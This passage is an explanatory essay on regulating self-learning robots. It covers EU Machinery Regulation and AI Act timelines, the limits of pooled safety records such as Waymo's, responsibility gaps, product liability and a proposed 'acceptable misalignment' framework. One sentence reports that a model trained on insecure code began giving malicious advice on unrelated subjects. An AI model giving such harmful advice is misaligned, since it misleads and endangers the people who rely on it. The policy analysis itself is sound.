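The Machinery Regulation sets a higher threshold for a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the laundry robot switched to starting with the other sleeve, it would upset its owner's expectations but fall far below this threshold.

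Reassessing a robot after every change gives the public the best evidence about the version in use, but it is slow. A robot that changes every night would need 365 assessments a year. If each took three months and the maker had to finish one before starting the next, the maker could release only four versions a year. Repairs would wait in the same queue, so people might spend months with a robot that its maker already knows how to make safer.

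### The European timetable

Many of these rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | When they apply |
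| --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Additional AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The last row exists because the omnibus removed most machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For aviation, the omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components.

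The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the omnibus mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time.

The transitional rules give makers a reason to freeze their systems. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, even to improve it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a system that changes its own weights has changed its design or is only working as designed.

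### Whether a safety record survives an update

A regulator could also judge a changing machine by its record in use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, probably has the largest such record for a robot. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

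Those miles come from at least five versions of the software, since Waymo issued recalls in February 2024, June 2024, May 2025 and December 2025 and fixed each problem with new software. The real number must be much higher, because most updates don't involve a recall.

A pooled figure can hide a bad version. Suppose the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over the first 260 million miles, and then an update made them no safer than human drivers for the last 10 million. Their overall crash rate, as a share of the human rate, would be

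(260 × 0.18 + 10 × 1.00) ÷ 270 ≈ 0.21

The company could still report 79% fewer crashes, although passengers in the current version would be getting no benefit at all.

The record is better evidence about how Waymo develops and tests its software. If the company had released 50 versions by the same procedure and all had proved safe, the regulator would have good reason to expect the next one to be safe. But the sample would be 50 versions, not 270 million miles. If the versions were independent, the regulator could be 95% confident, by the rule for clean trials, only that fewer than about 6% of new versions would be unsafe.

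On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so a count of injury crashes would not include these incidents. Most of the 270 million miles also came from city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The state was responding to particular behaviour in unusual conditions, so the suspension is compatible with a good record that measures average harm in mostly familiar ones.

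### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee its behaviour.
2. When a machine learns in use, its makers can't foresee what it will learn, and its operators can't check each decision.
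3. Therefore neither the makers nor the operators can fairly answer for harm that results from what it has learned.

Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept this gap, and he didn't consider the first option realistic.

The usual reply is that the first step requires too much foresight. Someone who leaves a robot to learn beside a staircase may not know when or how it will fall, but she knows that robots fall down stairs. Courts and ordinary people blame people for carelessness about a kind of harm, even when nobody could have predicted the particular accident. This reply covers most harms a household robot is likely to cause, such as collisions, burns and dropped objects.

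Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots usually work with people who set their goals, supervise them, and can stop or alter them. Those people can answer for the result as supervisors do. His argument is convincing when a company monitors its fleet, but less so when an owner can't see that an update has changed anything. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about military robots in 2015, suggested that a senior person could agree beforehand to take responsibility. That would settle who is accountable, though punishing a volunteer for something she couldn't have prevented seems close to scapegoating.

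Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, because deserving blame differs from owing people an explanation or having a duty to prevent harm. A company might be blameless for an accident and still owe an explanation of it. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues say in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) that accountability requires understanding why a system acted as it did and who made which decisions during development. In their interviews at five companies that develop AI, everyone called ethics useful, but nobody said their company's development practices took it into account.

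These replies narrow the gap, but they don't cover kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Before 2025, a developer who trained a model on insecure code could not reasonably have foreseen that it would give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If the developer had taken every sensible precaution, it is hard to see who would deserve blame.

The victim can still receive compensation, because liability for defective products doesn't depend on blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. When judging whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer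 who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect came from software, including updates, that was still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. This argument could succeed in the cases that worried Matthias, where a machine learns behaviour that its manufacturer could not have predicted.

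Victims will also need evidence of which software version was running. The Machinery Regulation requires that a log of safety software versions be kept for five years, and records of safety-related decisions by self-evolving machines for one year, but only so that the authorities can check compliance. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case.

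### Acceptable misalignment

The AI Act requires providers to judge whether the risk that remains after their precautions is acceptable, but it doesn't fully define "acceptable". In *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues propose a definition for robots that keep learning new skills. They argue that nobody can fully align such a robot with human values, because people disagree about values, values change, and engineers can't encode every exception. They conclude that makers should ask when the remaining failures are acceptable, as a playground designer does, knowing that some children will fall.

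They set three conditions:

- The risk must be limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are, whether it is reversible, and whether small harms could accumulate.
- Someone must be able to justify the risk publicly, including who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain redress.
- The judgement must be open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe has burned children as summers have grown hotter.

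Van Lier and colleagues think people should know what a robot can and cannot do, without having to foresee each action. They compare robots to animals, which "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". A dog owner can't say what her dog will do next, but she knows that it can't open a locked door. A robot's appearance also shouldn't mislead people, for example with eyes that don't see.

They would introduce robots gradually. After technical tests and an expert review of where it is suitable, a robot would work in an organisation such as a hospital or museum. People there would phase out unwanted behaviour and agree on an "authorized envelope" of behaviour that the robot may learn. Only then could the robot enter homes, where its learning would have to stay within the envelope. This is a form of advance approval, but the approved range is based on experience as well as the maker's forecast.

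The animal comparison is limited because a dog's habits usually change slowly and separately from other dogs' habits, while one update can change every robot of a given model at once. Such an update could make the expectations people have formed over years of living with these robots unreliable everywhere at the same time.

The envelope may also fail to cover behaviour that matters at home. A laundry robot that spent a year in a hotel would learn not to block the staff, but it might never encounter a toddler asleep in a pile of sheets. Even if engineers could confine its training to approved skills, that training could change how it performs other skills, so the robot would still need a safety filter as a backup to the envelope.

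The condition that risk be limited is in tension with the reason for the proposal. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that scenarios can anticipate a robot's future, because nobody knows how probable they are, yet assessing a risk normally requires some estimate of probability. Engineers can avoid this problem for harms that light limbs or a speed cap make impossible, but not for scalds from a kettle of boiling water. Being able to revise the judgement helps only after someone has noticed a problem, which may not happen until the robot has scalded a person.

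Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled who would oversee the stages or what laws would enforce them. Justification is likely to be especially difficult in homes. The owner of the laundry robot can read about its risks and decide to accept them, but guests who share the room with it are exposed to those risks without being asked.
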